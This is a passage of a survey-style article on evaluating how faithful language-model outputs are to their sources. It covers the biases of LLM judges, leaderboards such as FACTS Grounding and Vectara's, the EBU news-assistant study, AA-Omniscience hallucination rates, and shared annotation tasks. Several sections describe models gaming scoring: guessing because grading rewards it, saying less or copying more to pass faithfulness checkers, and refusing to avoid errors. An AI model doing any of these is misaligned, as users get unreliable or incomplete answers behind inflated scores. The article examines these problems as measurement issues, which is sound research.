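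As with other automatic checkers, judges with similar accuracy can make opposite errors. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 2,675 responses from RAGTruth, 35% of which human annotators had marked as hallucinated. They compared OpenAI's gpt-6-sol with decision models, which choose from a fixed set of answers and return a probability for each instead of writing text. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their figures.

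| Judge | Balanced accuracy | Hallucinations missed | False alarms | Responses flagged | Cost per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-sol | 82.7% | 5.9% | 28.8% | 52% | $4.10 |
| jev (decision model) | 82.5% | 20.6% | 14.4% | 37% | $0.08 |
| pplx (decision model) | 82.7% | 31.5% | 3.2% | 26% | $0.03 |

A researcher who counted the flagged responses would report a hallucination rate of 52% with gpt-6-sol and 26% with pplx. Some of gpt-6-sol's false alarms may be real errors that the annotators missed, but nobody can tell how many without rereading the texts.

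### The case for replacing people

The clearest advantage of language models over human judges is their lower cost. Tang and colleagues paid crowdworkers 25 cents to rate each news summary, or $250 per 1,000, about 60 times the price of using gpt-6-sol. Expert annotation costs far more than crowdwork. At the model's price, a researcher can check every output of every system instead of a sample.

Language models can also be more consistent judges than Tang and colleagues' workers, whose five-point ratings changed by almost a point when they repeated the task. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 model judges, found that two judges in commercial use had a test–retest reliability above 0.95. But both also had a severe position bias, meaning that their choice between two texts depended on the order of the texts. High test–retest reliability therefore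 doesn't show that a judge is accurate, since it may repeat the same mistakes. Most judges of faithfulness assess one text at a time, so position bias doesn't affect them.

A language model doesn't tire over a batch of long documents as people do. It can also work quickly, and gpt-6-sol took about two seconds per response on RAGTruth. Speed doesn't prove that a model reads carefully, but in Chen and colleagues' test on sources of up to 94,000 characters, a simple prompted judge was competitive with detectors trained for the task.

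Models also find errors that people miss, as the adjudication study of news summaries suggested. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) found the same in chatbots' answers to medical questions, although they checked whether the answers were true, not whether a source supported them. Annotators and GPT-5 looked for errors in each section of the answers. Medical experts then reviewed 834 sections, most of them ones on which the annotators and GPT-5 had not all agreed. The experts found errors in 703 sections, of which GPT-5 had flagged 75% and the average annotator 17%.

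Those figures make GPT-5 look better than it is, since many of the sections entered the review because GPT-5 had flagged them. The experts also found fault readily, reporting errors in 71% of the sections that GPT-5 had passed, and two experts reviewing the same section agreed barely more than chance would predict (alpha = 0.05). A separate group of fact-checkers, who had to find published evidence, was more discriminating. They found errors in 87% of the sections that GPT-5 had flagged and 48% of those it had passed. GPT-5's flags are therefore informative, but in this set of disputed cases, a pass is weak evidence that a section has no errors.

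### The case against

Rewording a request can change a language model's judgment. *JudgeSense* (2026) gave 25 judges the same requests in different words and compared how consistent each judge was with how consistent it was when the wording stayed the same. Rewording lowered agreement on all four tasks, by 0.181 for ratings on an ordered scale and by no more than 0.057 for the others. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tried two equivalent prompts on ten questions, 20 times each, and the majority verdict changed on several of them. Neither study was specifically about faithfulness, but Kochelka and colleagues saw a similar effect when models judged it. When they told DeepSeek whether the facts it was checking were real or invented, its scores rose by 0.148 and its agreement with people fell, while Kimi's scores hardly changed.

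A model judge's own beliefs can affect its scores. Kochelka and colleagues tested whether models are less faithful to data that contradicts what they have learned, so they made some inputs false by changing names and dates. One input dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, and a model wrote the true year, 1620, which is unfaithful to the input. The measured penalty for false inputs was 0.177 points when DeepSeek judged the outputs and 0.049 when Kimi judged the same ones. A study that relied on DeepSeek would have reported a clear effect that may barely exist. Kimi was also biased. It scored texts 0.35 points higher than people did when the input was true, but only 0.16 higher when it was false. The gap between those two figures is about four times the effect Kimi measured. This is a serious flaw because faithfulness should be judged against the source, regardless of what the judge knows.

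*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) explains that a model's bias towards its own text is hard to test because the text may actually be better. To account for this, *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) compares a judge's scores for its own summaries with three other judges' scores for the same summaries. Across four versions of the test, the judge's scores stayed within 1.5 points of the others', and in three they were slightly lower. Only one model judged itself, and no people took part, so the researchers don't rule out a smaller bias. The test also could not detect a preference shared by all four judges.

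**Shared errors.** A judge may miss a system's mistake because it is prone to the same mistake. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) raises this concern about GPT judges that assess clinical text from GPT models. Using a judge from another company may not solve this, because models from different companies often fail on the same cases. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on three sets of entailment problems, each of which 100 people had labelled. The nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that decision models also tend to make the same errors as ordinary language models. Since these two studies found that judges share errors with one another, judges probably also share errors with the systems they assess, but the studies don't show how often.

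Language models can confuse one criterion with another when they judge text. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) damaged good texts in 18 ways and asked judges to score them on one criterion at a time. A contradictory fact lowered GPT-3.5's faithfulness score by 3.49 points, as it should, but also lowered the fluency score by 2.80. Spelling mistakes lowered the faithfulness score by 0.69 points, while reversing a statement, so that Josh "will not call Brian", lowered it by only 0.42. GPT-4 was even more sensitive to irrelevant faults, and instructions to consider only the stated criterion helped little.

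Those models are obsolete, but newer tests point to a subtler weakness. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), seven judges were good at ignoring changes that should not affect a verdict but much worse at responding to changes that should. They detected when a claim was broadened but largely missed it when the claim was made more certain. That kind of change makes a summary unfaithful, as when "may reduce pain" becomes "reduces pain".

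### Combining people and models

The simplest mixed arrangement is a panel of models that vote. FACTS Grounding, for example, uses three judges. Kohli's result limits what voting can achieve. By a standard formula, if the errors of n judges all have the same correlation ρ with one another, the panel is worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Nine judges are worth two when ρ is about 0.44, and at that correlation even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.3. In Kohli's tests, the best single judge did at least as well as the full panel. Liu and colleagues found that a vote among three decision models was less accurate on RAGTruth than the best of the three alone. A panel can correct one model's lapses, but it leaves shared errors in place.

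A cascade uses a second judge only when the first is unsure. Liu and colleagues' best cascade reached 84.6% on RAGTruth, about two points above gpt-6-sol, for a few per cent of the cost. They chose its settings on the same data, but a fairer test lowered such scores by at most half a point. The main weakness of a cascade is that it doesn't recheck the first judge's confident mistakes. Across the five kinds of hallucination in the study, gpt-6-sol made 69% of its errors with at least 90% confidence, so a cascade that began with it would miss most of them.

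Having people review the cases where models and annotators disagree is likely to be useful, but it misses cases where both make the same wrong judgment. Cecil and Freedman could estimate how often this happens because they had deliberately introduced errors into some of the answers. In 35 sections that should have contained such an error, neither the annotators nor GPT-5 flagged anything, so a review of disagreements would have skipped all 35. Adding a random sample of the agreed cases to the review would show how common these shared mistakes are.

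Researchers who can't afford many human labels can use artificial tests to choose a judge. Ludwick and Hsiao's program alters texts in ways that should raise a score, lower it or leave it unchanged, and counts how often a judge's scores respond correctly. It ranked 11 judges of faithfulness in nearly the same order as human labels did (a rank correlation of 0.85). The ranking helps a researcher pick the best judge available, but it doesn't show how often that judge is wrong on real outputs. Ludwick and Hsiao also used GPT-5.2, rather than people, to determine which test cases were valid.

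The most efficient approach is to have people label a sample, choose the judge that agrees with them best, and let it score the rest. Kochelka and colleagues labelled 648 of about 102,000 outputs, or 0.6%. Overall agreement on such a sample is not enough to show that a judge is reliable. DeepSeek's scores on the larger sample were within one point of the human scores 81% of the time but still exaggerated the effect under study. Kimi was too lenient on true inputs, which the researchers found only by comparing its scores with human scores separately for true and false inputs. A study comparing two summarisers needs the same check for each, with enough human labels from both to show whether the judge scores them by the same standard.

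## What do current scores say about how faithful systems are?

Two leading tests give models a source text to work from. The best published scores imply that models add or distort something in about 6% of short summaries on one test and fail about 24% of requests about a document on the other. The gap is smaller than it looks because the tests define failure differently. Neither test covers the newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

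### Answers based on a document

Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding tests answers based on a supplied document, and language models judge each response in two stages (Google DeepMind, 2024). They first check whether the response addresses the request, and disqualify it if it does not. They then check whether the document supports everything in the response. The original judges were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Averaging their scores gives some protection against a judge that favours its own developer's models.

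The table gives results that *The FACTS Leaderboard* published in December 2025 for the second version of the test. The last column comes from a separate part of the suite, in which models answer factual questions from memory. The document scores have a margin of error of two to three points.

| Model | With a document | From memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% |
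| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 30.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 56.1% | 20.4% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | 51.5% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |
| o4 mini | 29.3% | 20.5% |

*The FACTS Leaderboard* points out that how well a model answers from a document is a poor guide to how well it answers from memory. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro score equally when they have a document but 46 points apart when they don't. OpenAI's o3 scores well from memory but has one of the lowest document scores.

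Newer models are not always more faithful. Gemini 3 Pro scored five points lower on the document test than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger drop than the margin of error can explain. It scored 13 points higher when answering from memory. By March 2026 GPT-5.2 led the document test with 76.17%, according to Mikhail Doroshenko's newsletter on AI evaluations. That is nearly seven points above GPT-5 but only two above Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the best score had hardly risen.

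A score of 76% does not mean that 24% of what the model wrote was unsupported. One unsupported claim fails the whole response, so longer responses have more chances to fail. If each claim has an independent probability q of being supported, a response with n claims passes with probability

qⁿ

Suppose q, the chance that a claim is supported, is 98.5%. A response with 20 claims then passes 74% of the time, and one with five claims passes 93% of the time. The same model, with the same error rate per claim, would seem to fail more than three times as often on the longer task. Real errors tend to cluster, and these lengths are only illustrative, but the calculation shows that a model can fail one response in four while making very few unsupported claims.

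The headline score also combines two kinds of failure. A response that invents a figure and one that ignores the request both score zero, so we can't tell from o3's 36.2% how many of its failures involved unfaithfulness.

### Summaries of short texts

Vectara, a company that sells tools for answering questions from documents, runs a leaderboard for summaries. Each model summarizes the same articles, which Vectara keeps private. The company's own detector, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), then scores each summary from 0 to 1. Any summary scoring below 0.5 counts as a hallucination, so a score of 0.49 hurts a model's ranking as much as a score of 0.01, while a score of 0.51 doesn't hurt it.

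The ranking can be only as accurate as the detector used to produce it. When Bao and colleagues compared automatic detectors with the human labels in FaithBench, the best reached a balanced accuracy of only 62%. FaithBench concentrates on hard cases, so detectors should do better on ordinary summaries. But leading models make few obvious errors, so their order on a leaderboard may depend largely on hard cases like these.

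*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), by Vectara staff and colleagues at three universities, discusses the weaknesses of Vectara's own leaderboard and its judge, HHEM, and proposes another judge, FaithJudge. FaithJudge is a language model whose prompt includes summaries that people have annotated for hallucinations, so it can look for similar mistakes in new summaries.

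The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives hallucination rates for selected models. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest, 6.26%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 6.65%. GPT-4.1 had 11.94%, GPT-4o 15.85%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 16.05% and Qwen2.5-72B 20.74%. Every rate on the poster corresponds to a whole number of summaries out of 511. If the test used 511 summaries, Flash hallucinated in 32 and Pro in 34, which is effectively a tie, and GPT-4o hallucinated in one fewer than Claude.

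### Why the rankings differ

Three of these models also appear in the FACTS table. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Flash by 4.3 points on FACTS Grounding but did slightly worse on the summaries. GPT-4.1 did worst of the three on both tests, but its failure rate was 54% on one and 12% on the other.

The two tests agree more closely on how models compare with each other. GPT-4.1 failed about twice as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro on both. This could be luck, since the tests have only three models in common, but it suggests that the large difference in failure rates between the tests comes mostly from the tasks and the scoring. A model has few chances to make a mistake when it summarizes a short passage. A request about a document may call for a longer answer, and the model can also fail by not answering the request.

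The choice of judge can change the order as well as the rates, since automatic checkers, as Godbole and Jia found, tend to mistrust paraphrase. Take two imaginary summarisers. One copies heavily and is unfaithful in 4% of its summaries, while the other paraphrases and is unfaithful in 3%. A checker catches 80% of the real errors from both, but wrongly flags 1% of the copier's faithful summaries and 4% of the paraphraser's. The measured rates would be

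copier: 0.80 × 4% + 0.01 × 96% ≈ 4.2%

paraphraser: 0.80 × 3% + 0.04 × 97% ≈ 6.3%

The more faithful system comes second by a clear margin. Testing more summaries wouldn't correct the ranking, because the checker would make the same mistakes on them.

### How journalists rated AI assistants

People who use AI for news usually ask an assistant a question and leave it to find the sources. The largest human evaluation of this came from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public media organisations in 18 countries tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages, and professional journalists judged the answers.

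Particle.news' *Global Study Finds AI Assistants Misstate News in Nearly Half of Responses* summarises a study in which journalists assessed about 3,000 answers and found a significant problem in 45%. Serious sourcing errors, such as missing or incorrect citations, affected 31%, and major inaccuracies or outdated facts affected 20%. At least 6% of answers must have had both faults, because the two figures add up to 51%, which is 6 points more than the 45% with any significant problem.

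The sourcing figure is the closer of the two to a measure of faithfulness. An assistant that gives the right election result but cites an article that never mentions it has made a sourcing error, not a factual one. If it accurately repeats an outdated article, its answer is faithful but inaccurate. Even the 31% is not a rate of unfaithful answers, because it includes answers with no citation.

Gemini had significant problems in about three-quarters of its answers, mostly because of sourcing. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three must have averaged about 35%. In its press release, EBU (2025) concluded that the problem was systemic and not tied to any language, market or assistant. The results support this in that every assistant had a high error rate, but Gemini's rate, about twice that of its rivals, is also evidence that the choice of assistant matters a great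 deal.

The evaluators were journalists with an interest in the outcome. The foreword to the EBU and BBC report calls for publishers to have more control over how AI assistants use their content, and criticises widespread unauthorised use. Anonymising the answers should have kept the journalists from favouring one assistant over another, but not from judging all four harshly. But journalists also know their own reporting well, so they are better placed than most annotators to notice when an answer distorts it.

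This was the second round of the research, following a smaller study that the BBC published in February 2025. The EBU said after the second round that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. No third round seems to have followed, so the 45% describes assistants that are now more than a year old. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact has started its own series of reports on chatbots, beginning with *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*.

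### What a 59% hallucination rate means

Some of the most widely quoted hallucination rates don't measure faithfulness to a source. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, tests a model on factual questions in subjects such as law, health and software engineering, which it must answer from memory. The benchmark measures factuality and the model's tendency to decline questions it can't answer correctly.

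Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. It would be easy to conclude that Astra gets 59% of its answers wrong. In fact the rate leaves out every question that the model answered correctly:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

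Suppose Astra answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. The 59% rate applies to the other 40, so Astra gives about 24 wrong answers and declines or partially answers the remaining 16 or so.

Because of this denominator, a knowledgeable model can have a high hallucination rate and still make few errors. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the benchmark with 79% of questions right and a net score of 67. The net score appears to be the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. If so, the model gave wrong answers to about 12% of the questions. Since it failed to answer 21% correctly, its hallucination rate would be 12 out of 21, or about 57%, almost the same as Astra's.

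A low rate can also be misleading. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, at 4%, but LFM3-1.7B is third, at 8%. It is a tiny model, with 1.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. It can't store much information about law or medicine, so it presumably leaves most of the questions unanswered. That is sensible, but it doesn't make the model a good source of facts.

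Scores can improve over time more because models guess less than because they know more. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, while accuracy had risen only modestly. If both models had answered half of the questions correctly, wrong answers would have fallen from 46 to about 26 per 100 questions because the newer model declined to guess more often.

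The 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra looks like a partial reversal, but the benchmark changed in October, when Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. That change lowers accuracy for most models. It should affect the hallucination rate much less, because that rate excludes questions the model got right, so Astra may have become more likely to guess. To confirm this, both models would have to be tested on the same questions.

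Models have clearly improved at this kind of test. When the original version came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly, which means their net scores were below zero. A net score of 67 a year later, on harder questions, is a large advance in factuality, but it does not show that models have improved equally at keeping to what a document says.

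### How scoring encourages guessing

Researchers at OpenAI argued in 2025 that models guess partly because the usual grading rewards guessing. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a guess with only a 10% chance of being right still earns 0.1 points on average. Developers who choose between versions of a model by accuracy will therefore tend to choose the one that guesses more.

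Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the instructions. Let p be the model's confidence in its answer and k the penalty for being wrong. The expected score for answering is

p − k(1 − p)

Declining scores zero, so the model should answer only if this expression is above zero. To make the break-even point equal to a chosen confidence threshold t, the penalty has to be

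k = t / (1 − t)

For a threshold of 75%, k = 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. If a model is exactly 75% sure, its expected gain from answering is 0.75 − 3 × 0.25 = 0 points. At 90% the expected gain is 0.6 points, and at 60% the expected loss is 0.6 points.

The next table shows how two imaginary models that know the same amount score under three scoring methods. The bold model guesses on 24 questions that the cautious model declines to answer, and gets four right and 20 wrong.

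| Out of 100 questions | Bold model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 56 |
| Wrong | 24 | 4 |
| Declined | 16 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 56% |
| Hallucination rate | 60% | 9% |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 36 | 52 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −12 | 44 |

The bold model scores higher than the cautious one on accuracy alone, but lower under either penalty. AA-Omniscience's net score seems to use a penalty of 1, so guessing raises a model's expected score whenever it is more than 50% sure. That threshold may suit trivia questions, but a lawyer or a doctor would probably want a much higher one.

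A penalty for wrong answers helps only if the model's confidence is a reasonable guide to its accuracy. A model that assigns 90% confidence to answers that are right half the time will keep guessing under a penalty of 3 and lose one point per guess on average. The penalty at least makes this overconfidence visible in the score, which accuracy does not.

The FACTS scores for answering from memory are accuracy figures, so they have the problem that OpenAI's researchers describe. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6%, but that number alone doesn't show whether it answered the rest wrongly or declined many of them, which makes a considerable difference to someone relying on the answers.

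### Is the more faithful text the better one?

A system can get a high faithfulness score by writing very little. Suppose an article makes four main points: the council approved its budget on Tuesday, the budget will close two libraries, the finance officer warned that reserves would run out within a year, and residents plan to appeal. The table compares three possible responses to a request for a summary.

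| Response | Claims supported | Main points covered |
|---|---|---|
| "The council approved its budget on Tuesday." | 1 of 1 | 1 of 4 |
| A summary of all four points that says "within a month" | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| "I can't summarise this article." | No claims to check | 0 of 4 |

The single copied sentence scores 100% on the share of supported claims, and the fuller summary scores 75%. Under the stricter rule, one error fails the whole text, so the summary fails and the copied sentence passes. But a resident who reads only the copied sentence won't learn that the libraries are closing. The refusal is harder to score because 0 out of 0 has no value, so someone has to decide whether to count it as a pass, a failure or neither.

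Evidence from older systems suggests that this problem occurs in practice. Summarisers that copied whole sentences and the basketball template both avoided most errors because they had little room to invent. The systems that Wang retrained on cleaner texts wrote shorter reports, so part of their gain in accuracy may have come from saying less.

Copying has a further advantage if the score comes from an automatic checker that tends to mark paraphrases as unfaithful, as in the example of the two summarisers. Training a system to score higher on such a checker could make it quote more and explain less, even if its real error rate stays the same.

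The newest models still omit key facts. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol on SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA, one of the tests in its index of coding ability, because it was more likely to leave such facts out. The model's score on the firm's general intelligence index rose by two points. A test that checked only whether Sol's claims had support would have missed the decline and might have recorded an improvement, since a response with fewer claims has fewer that could be unsupported.

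The eligibility stage in FACTS Grounding removes the reward for refusing or evading, because a response that doesn't address the request scores zero however well the document supports it. It is less effective against omission. The copied sentence about the council would fail if the user had asked for a full summary, but it would probably pass if the user had asked what the council decided on Tuesday, even though a good answer would mention the libraries.

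The news study's companion toolkit, also by the EBU and BBC, includes among its errors refusing to answer a legitimate news question and using an over-confident tone. An assistant that follows it therefore can't avoid criticism simply by refusing more often or guessing more confidently. AA-Omniscience doesn't penalize declining to answer, but a model that declines every question gets a net score of zero, far below the leading models.

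Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work that Artificial Analysis runs with the legal AI company Harvey, has the most demanding rule. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every grading criterion. AI agents carry out 120 private tasks across 24 areas of law, and three judges grade each document against criteria specific to the task. Since version 1.1, the judges have also checked the work against the source documents.

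An agent that only copies one sentence from the sources will fail the criteria, and one that covers everything but invents a clause will fail the check against the sources. Doing well on one requirement can't make up for failing the other, as it could if the scores were averaged. The result still depends on which hallucinations the judges consider material, and a single pass rate doesn't show whether a weak agent omitted too much or invented too much.

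## What would make results comparable?

In their 2026 trend study, Schmidtová and colleagues warn that "faithfulness" could become as vague a term as "accuracy". They recommend shared annotation tasks for faithfulness, like those in machine translation. Every year, the organisers of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) have competing systems translate the same texts and ask people to judge the results. Shared tasks would remove several of the differences that make two faithfulness scores hard to compare, though only for the systems and texts included.

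### How the translation evaluations work

WMT's organisers pick recent texts that the systems are unlikely to have seen, and every team translates all of them. Trained annotators then judge the translations using the same instructions. Developers of automatic metrics score the same translations, and the organisers check how well each metric agrees with the annotators, both on the ranking of systems and on individual passages. Because the human judgements are public, anyone who invents a metric later can test it against them.

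One of the methods, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), asks annotators to mark each error and record its type and severity. A common weighting gives 5 points to a major error and 1 to a minor one:

MQM = 5 × (major errors) + 1 × (minor errors)

A lower score is better. Suppose a French sentence means "The council approved the budget on Tuesday", and two systems translate it.

| Translation | Errors | MQM | Without grammar |
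|---|---|---|---|
| "The council rejected budget on Tuesday." | "rejected" (mistranslation, major); missing "the" (grammar, minor) | 5 + 1 = 6 | 5 |
| "The council has approved the budget on Tuesday evening." | "evening" (addition, minor); "has approved" (grammar, minor) | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 |

The MQM total includes grammar errors, so it is not a faithfulness score. But because annotators record the type of each error, anyone can recalculate the total without them, as in the last column. A faithfulness score would also have to exclude omissions, which MQM counts as accuracy errors.

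The weights are debatable. Under this scheme, five small additions count as much as turning an approval into a rejection, and few readers of council news would accept that. If the organisers publish the marks, readers can apply their own weights.

Few researchers outside translation mark errors this way. In the trend study, the share of human-evaluation papers that mention marking passages that contain errors rose from 3.7% in 2015 to 8.0% in 2025. The share that mention rating scales rose by more, from 13.8% to 28.7%.

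### Standard names for criteria

A shared task also needs an agreed name for what its annotators judge. QCET, the Quality Criteria for Evaluation Taxonomy, provides standard names and definitions. In *Standard Quality Criteria Derived from Current NLP Evaluations*, Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025) derived QCET's 114 criteria from 933 evaluations.

QCET first sorts criteria by whether they judge the text on its own or against the input, target outputs (which this field often calls references), or something outside the system. It then separates criteria based on countable errors from looser ones such as fluency, and from features such as length, where more may be better or worse. Finally, it divides criteria by whether they apply to the text's form, its content, or the text as a whole.

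Faithfulness and factuality both concern errors in content, so they differ only at the first step. The table applies the four relevant criteria to the earlier summary "Zac Goldsmith will contest the 2016 London mayoral election", whose source doesn't give the year.

| QCET criterion | Judged against | Does "2016" count as an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Absence of Additions | The input | Yes, the article doesn't give the year |
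| Consistency with Input | The input | No, nothing in the article conflicts with it |
| Factual Truth | The real world | No, the election took place in 2016 |
| Relative Factual Accuracy | A chosen outside source | Only if that source gives another year |

Strict faithfulness combines the first two criteria. A study that penalises only contradictions measures just the second, and using that criterion's QCET name would make this clear.

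Absence of Additions does not fit summarisation perfectly. *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025) defines it for tasks in which omissions are errors too, typically because the output should express everything in the input, whereas summaries are supposed to leave things out. Yet the same paper applies the criterion to a system that writes short highlights of holiday accommodation, and explains that penalising omissions would be unsuitable there. It seems right to use the criterion this way, and the definition seems too narrow.

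To find the right QCET name for an existing study, Belz and colleagues look at the name the researchers used, their definition and the question they asked annotators. If these conflict, they go by the question. One study reported "naturalness" but asked whether a native speaker could have produced the text, so the QCET name is Native Speaker Likeness.

As a shortcut, Yang and colleagues had a language model match the names of thousands of criteria to QCET labels. Two annotators gave a sample of 155 matches average scores of 4.45 and 4.81 out of 5. But a label can fit a criterion's name and still be wrong for the study, as probably happened when the model matched "factual consistency" to Factual Truth. QCET is more reliable when researchers choose the label for their own study, since they know what they asked.

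### A standard reporting sheet

The Human Evaluation Datasheet (HEDS) records how a study was run as well as what it measured. *HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2025) describes the latest version, an online form with sections on the paper, the systems, the outputs and annotators, the criteria, and ethics. Researchers fill in the criteria section once per criterion, giving the name and definition annotators saw and the matching QCET name.

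The new version splits up questions that asked for several things at once. It replaces the question about what kind of evaluators took part with separate questions about whether they were experts, whether they were paid, whether the authors already knew them and whether any of them were authors. It also asks how consistently each annotator repeated their own judgements.

Ideally, researchers fill in the HEDS sheet before they collect any labels, so that it is harder to change the design to suit the results. They can then attach the sheet to the paper. Teams that repeat published evaluations also use these sheets to match the original design.

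Researchers studying hallucination rarely use HEDS, a standard sheet for reporting human evaluations. In their 2025 survey, Schmidtová and colleagues found a standard sheet in only one of 64 evaluations. Most of the researchers could have used HEDS, since it first appeared in 2021 and 60 of the evaluations were published in 2022 or later. The work involved is a more likely reason they didn't. Shimorina and Belz (2022), who created HEDS, call the overhead "substantial", and Belz and Thomson acknowledge it but report that it falls with practice.

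A shorter form might work better. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) selects 20 questions from the first version, including how researchers chose the outputs and what evaluators saw. None of them directly covers agreement between annotators, so a faithfulness study would need to add to the list.

### What shared hallucination tasks have achieved

Researchers have already run several shared tasks on hallucination. These tasks compare programs that detect hallucinations, whereas WMT also compares the systems that generate the text.

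*SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6*, the competition with 4,000 labelled outputs, is also called SHROOM. *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2024 Task 6* (2024), by one of the competing teams, explains that the outputs were translations, paraphrases and definitions of words. Teams had to predict each output's label and the probability that it was a hallucination. They knew which model had produced each output in one track but not in the other. The data specified whether the information needed to judge each output was in the source, a reference text or both, so overall accuracy doesn't purely measure how well a program detects unfaithfulness to a source.

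Its 2025 successor, Mu-SHROOM, covered answers from language models in 14 languages, including Arabic, Basque, Finnish and Hindi. Programs had to locate the hallucinated characters. *keepitsimple at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) gives the main score, intersection over union. If P is the set of characters that the program marks and G the set that annotators marked, then

IoU = |P ∩ G| / |P ∪ G|

*NCL-UoR at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Hong, Markchom and colleagues, 2025) reports a high ranking with an average IoU of 0.53. That score is better than it sounds, because small differences in what is marked lower IoU sharply when errors are short. If annotators mark "in 2014" and the program marks only "2014", the program has found the error but scores 0.57, because it matched four of seven characters.

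Mu-SHROOM was closer to a test of factuality than of faithfulness. The system in *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), for example, had to retrieve material to check each answer against.

HalluScoring 2026, the Arabic competition run by Alansari and colleagues, also tested factuality, with thirteen teams taking part. The best detector had an AUC of 0.772 on 1,030 answers to new questions, barely above the 0.764 of the organisers' best baseline. The best AUC was 0.767 on a second test of 412 answers from two language models whose output was not in the training data. The rules limited systems to 13 billion parameters and banned searching for evidence, so these figures don't measure what the strongest current models can do.

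In another part of the competition, systems had to detect hallucinations and pick the right answer from six options. They could see the options while deciding whether an answer was hallucinated. The best combined scores were 0.88 for questions on Islam and 0.86 for general knowledge. When systems couldn't see the options, the best scores were 0.86 and 0.83.

These competitions have produced labelled data in many languages, but their results don't show whether detectors are improving, because the design keeps changing. The main score was accuracy in 2024 and overlap between passages in 2025. The 2026 edition moved to models that interpret images, with 4,800 test samples in four languages (*Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026*, 2026). A task modelled on WMT would need to keep its core design for several years.

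### Objections to a shared task

Different uses need different definitions of faithfulness, so no single rule on whether to count a true detail missing from the source as an error would suit all of them. The organisers could standardise the annotations and let users decide what counts as an error. Annotators would mark "2016" as unsupported and record that it does not contradict the source. A news publisher could then ignore it, while a hospital could count it as an error. This would not help with open-ended writing that has no source, so a faithfulness task should exclude such writing.

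Annotation is also expensive. Thomson and Reiter paid roughly $30 to have one basketball report checked. At that rate, marking 100 texts from each of ten systems would cost $30,000, which is a lot for one team but manageable if the field shares it. The trend study's figures imply that nearly 200 papers with human evaluation mentioned faithfulness in 2025, so an even split would be about $155 per paper. Checking texts against longer sources would cost more, and teams would still need automatic metrics for day-to-day development.

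A public test set soon becomes less useful, because developers may train on it and new models make different mistakes. HalluScoring's organisers kept their test data secret and ran the teams' programs themselves. The top detector for new questions had an AUC of 0.941 on the public development data but 0.772 on the hidden test. The public score alone would have been badly misleading, even though part of the drop arose because the test used only questions chosen to provoke hallucinations, while the development data was mixed.

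Keeping test data secret can limit which models take part, however. HalluScoring accepted only models that are openly available for research, which excludes the leading commercial ones. The SHROOM-Visions organisers withheld only the labels and collected predictions, which lets any model compete but exposes the test inputs. Using new texts every year solves both problems but makes it harder to compare results across years. Running a few old systems on each new set would show whether the texts had become harder.

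The last objection is that a single label hides disagreement. Suppose all five annotators reject the summary with the wrong "Karen" line, but only three reject the one about "a small terrier named Tomorrow". A majority vote would give both summaries the same label, unfaithful. Publishing the share of annotators who objected, as the SHROOM tasks do in effect, would show that 100% rejected the first and 60% rejected the second.

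Publishing each annotator's labels under an anonymous number would be better still. If 60% of annotators mark a text as unfaithful, the others may have been careless, or the text may be ambiguous. Individual labels show whether the same people mark almost everything as faithful. They also let others calculate agreement in their own way or try a stricter rule. The organisers should publish the labels from before and after annotators discuss them, because discussion helps to separate oversight from ambiguity.

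### A minimum report

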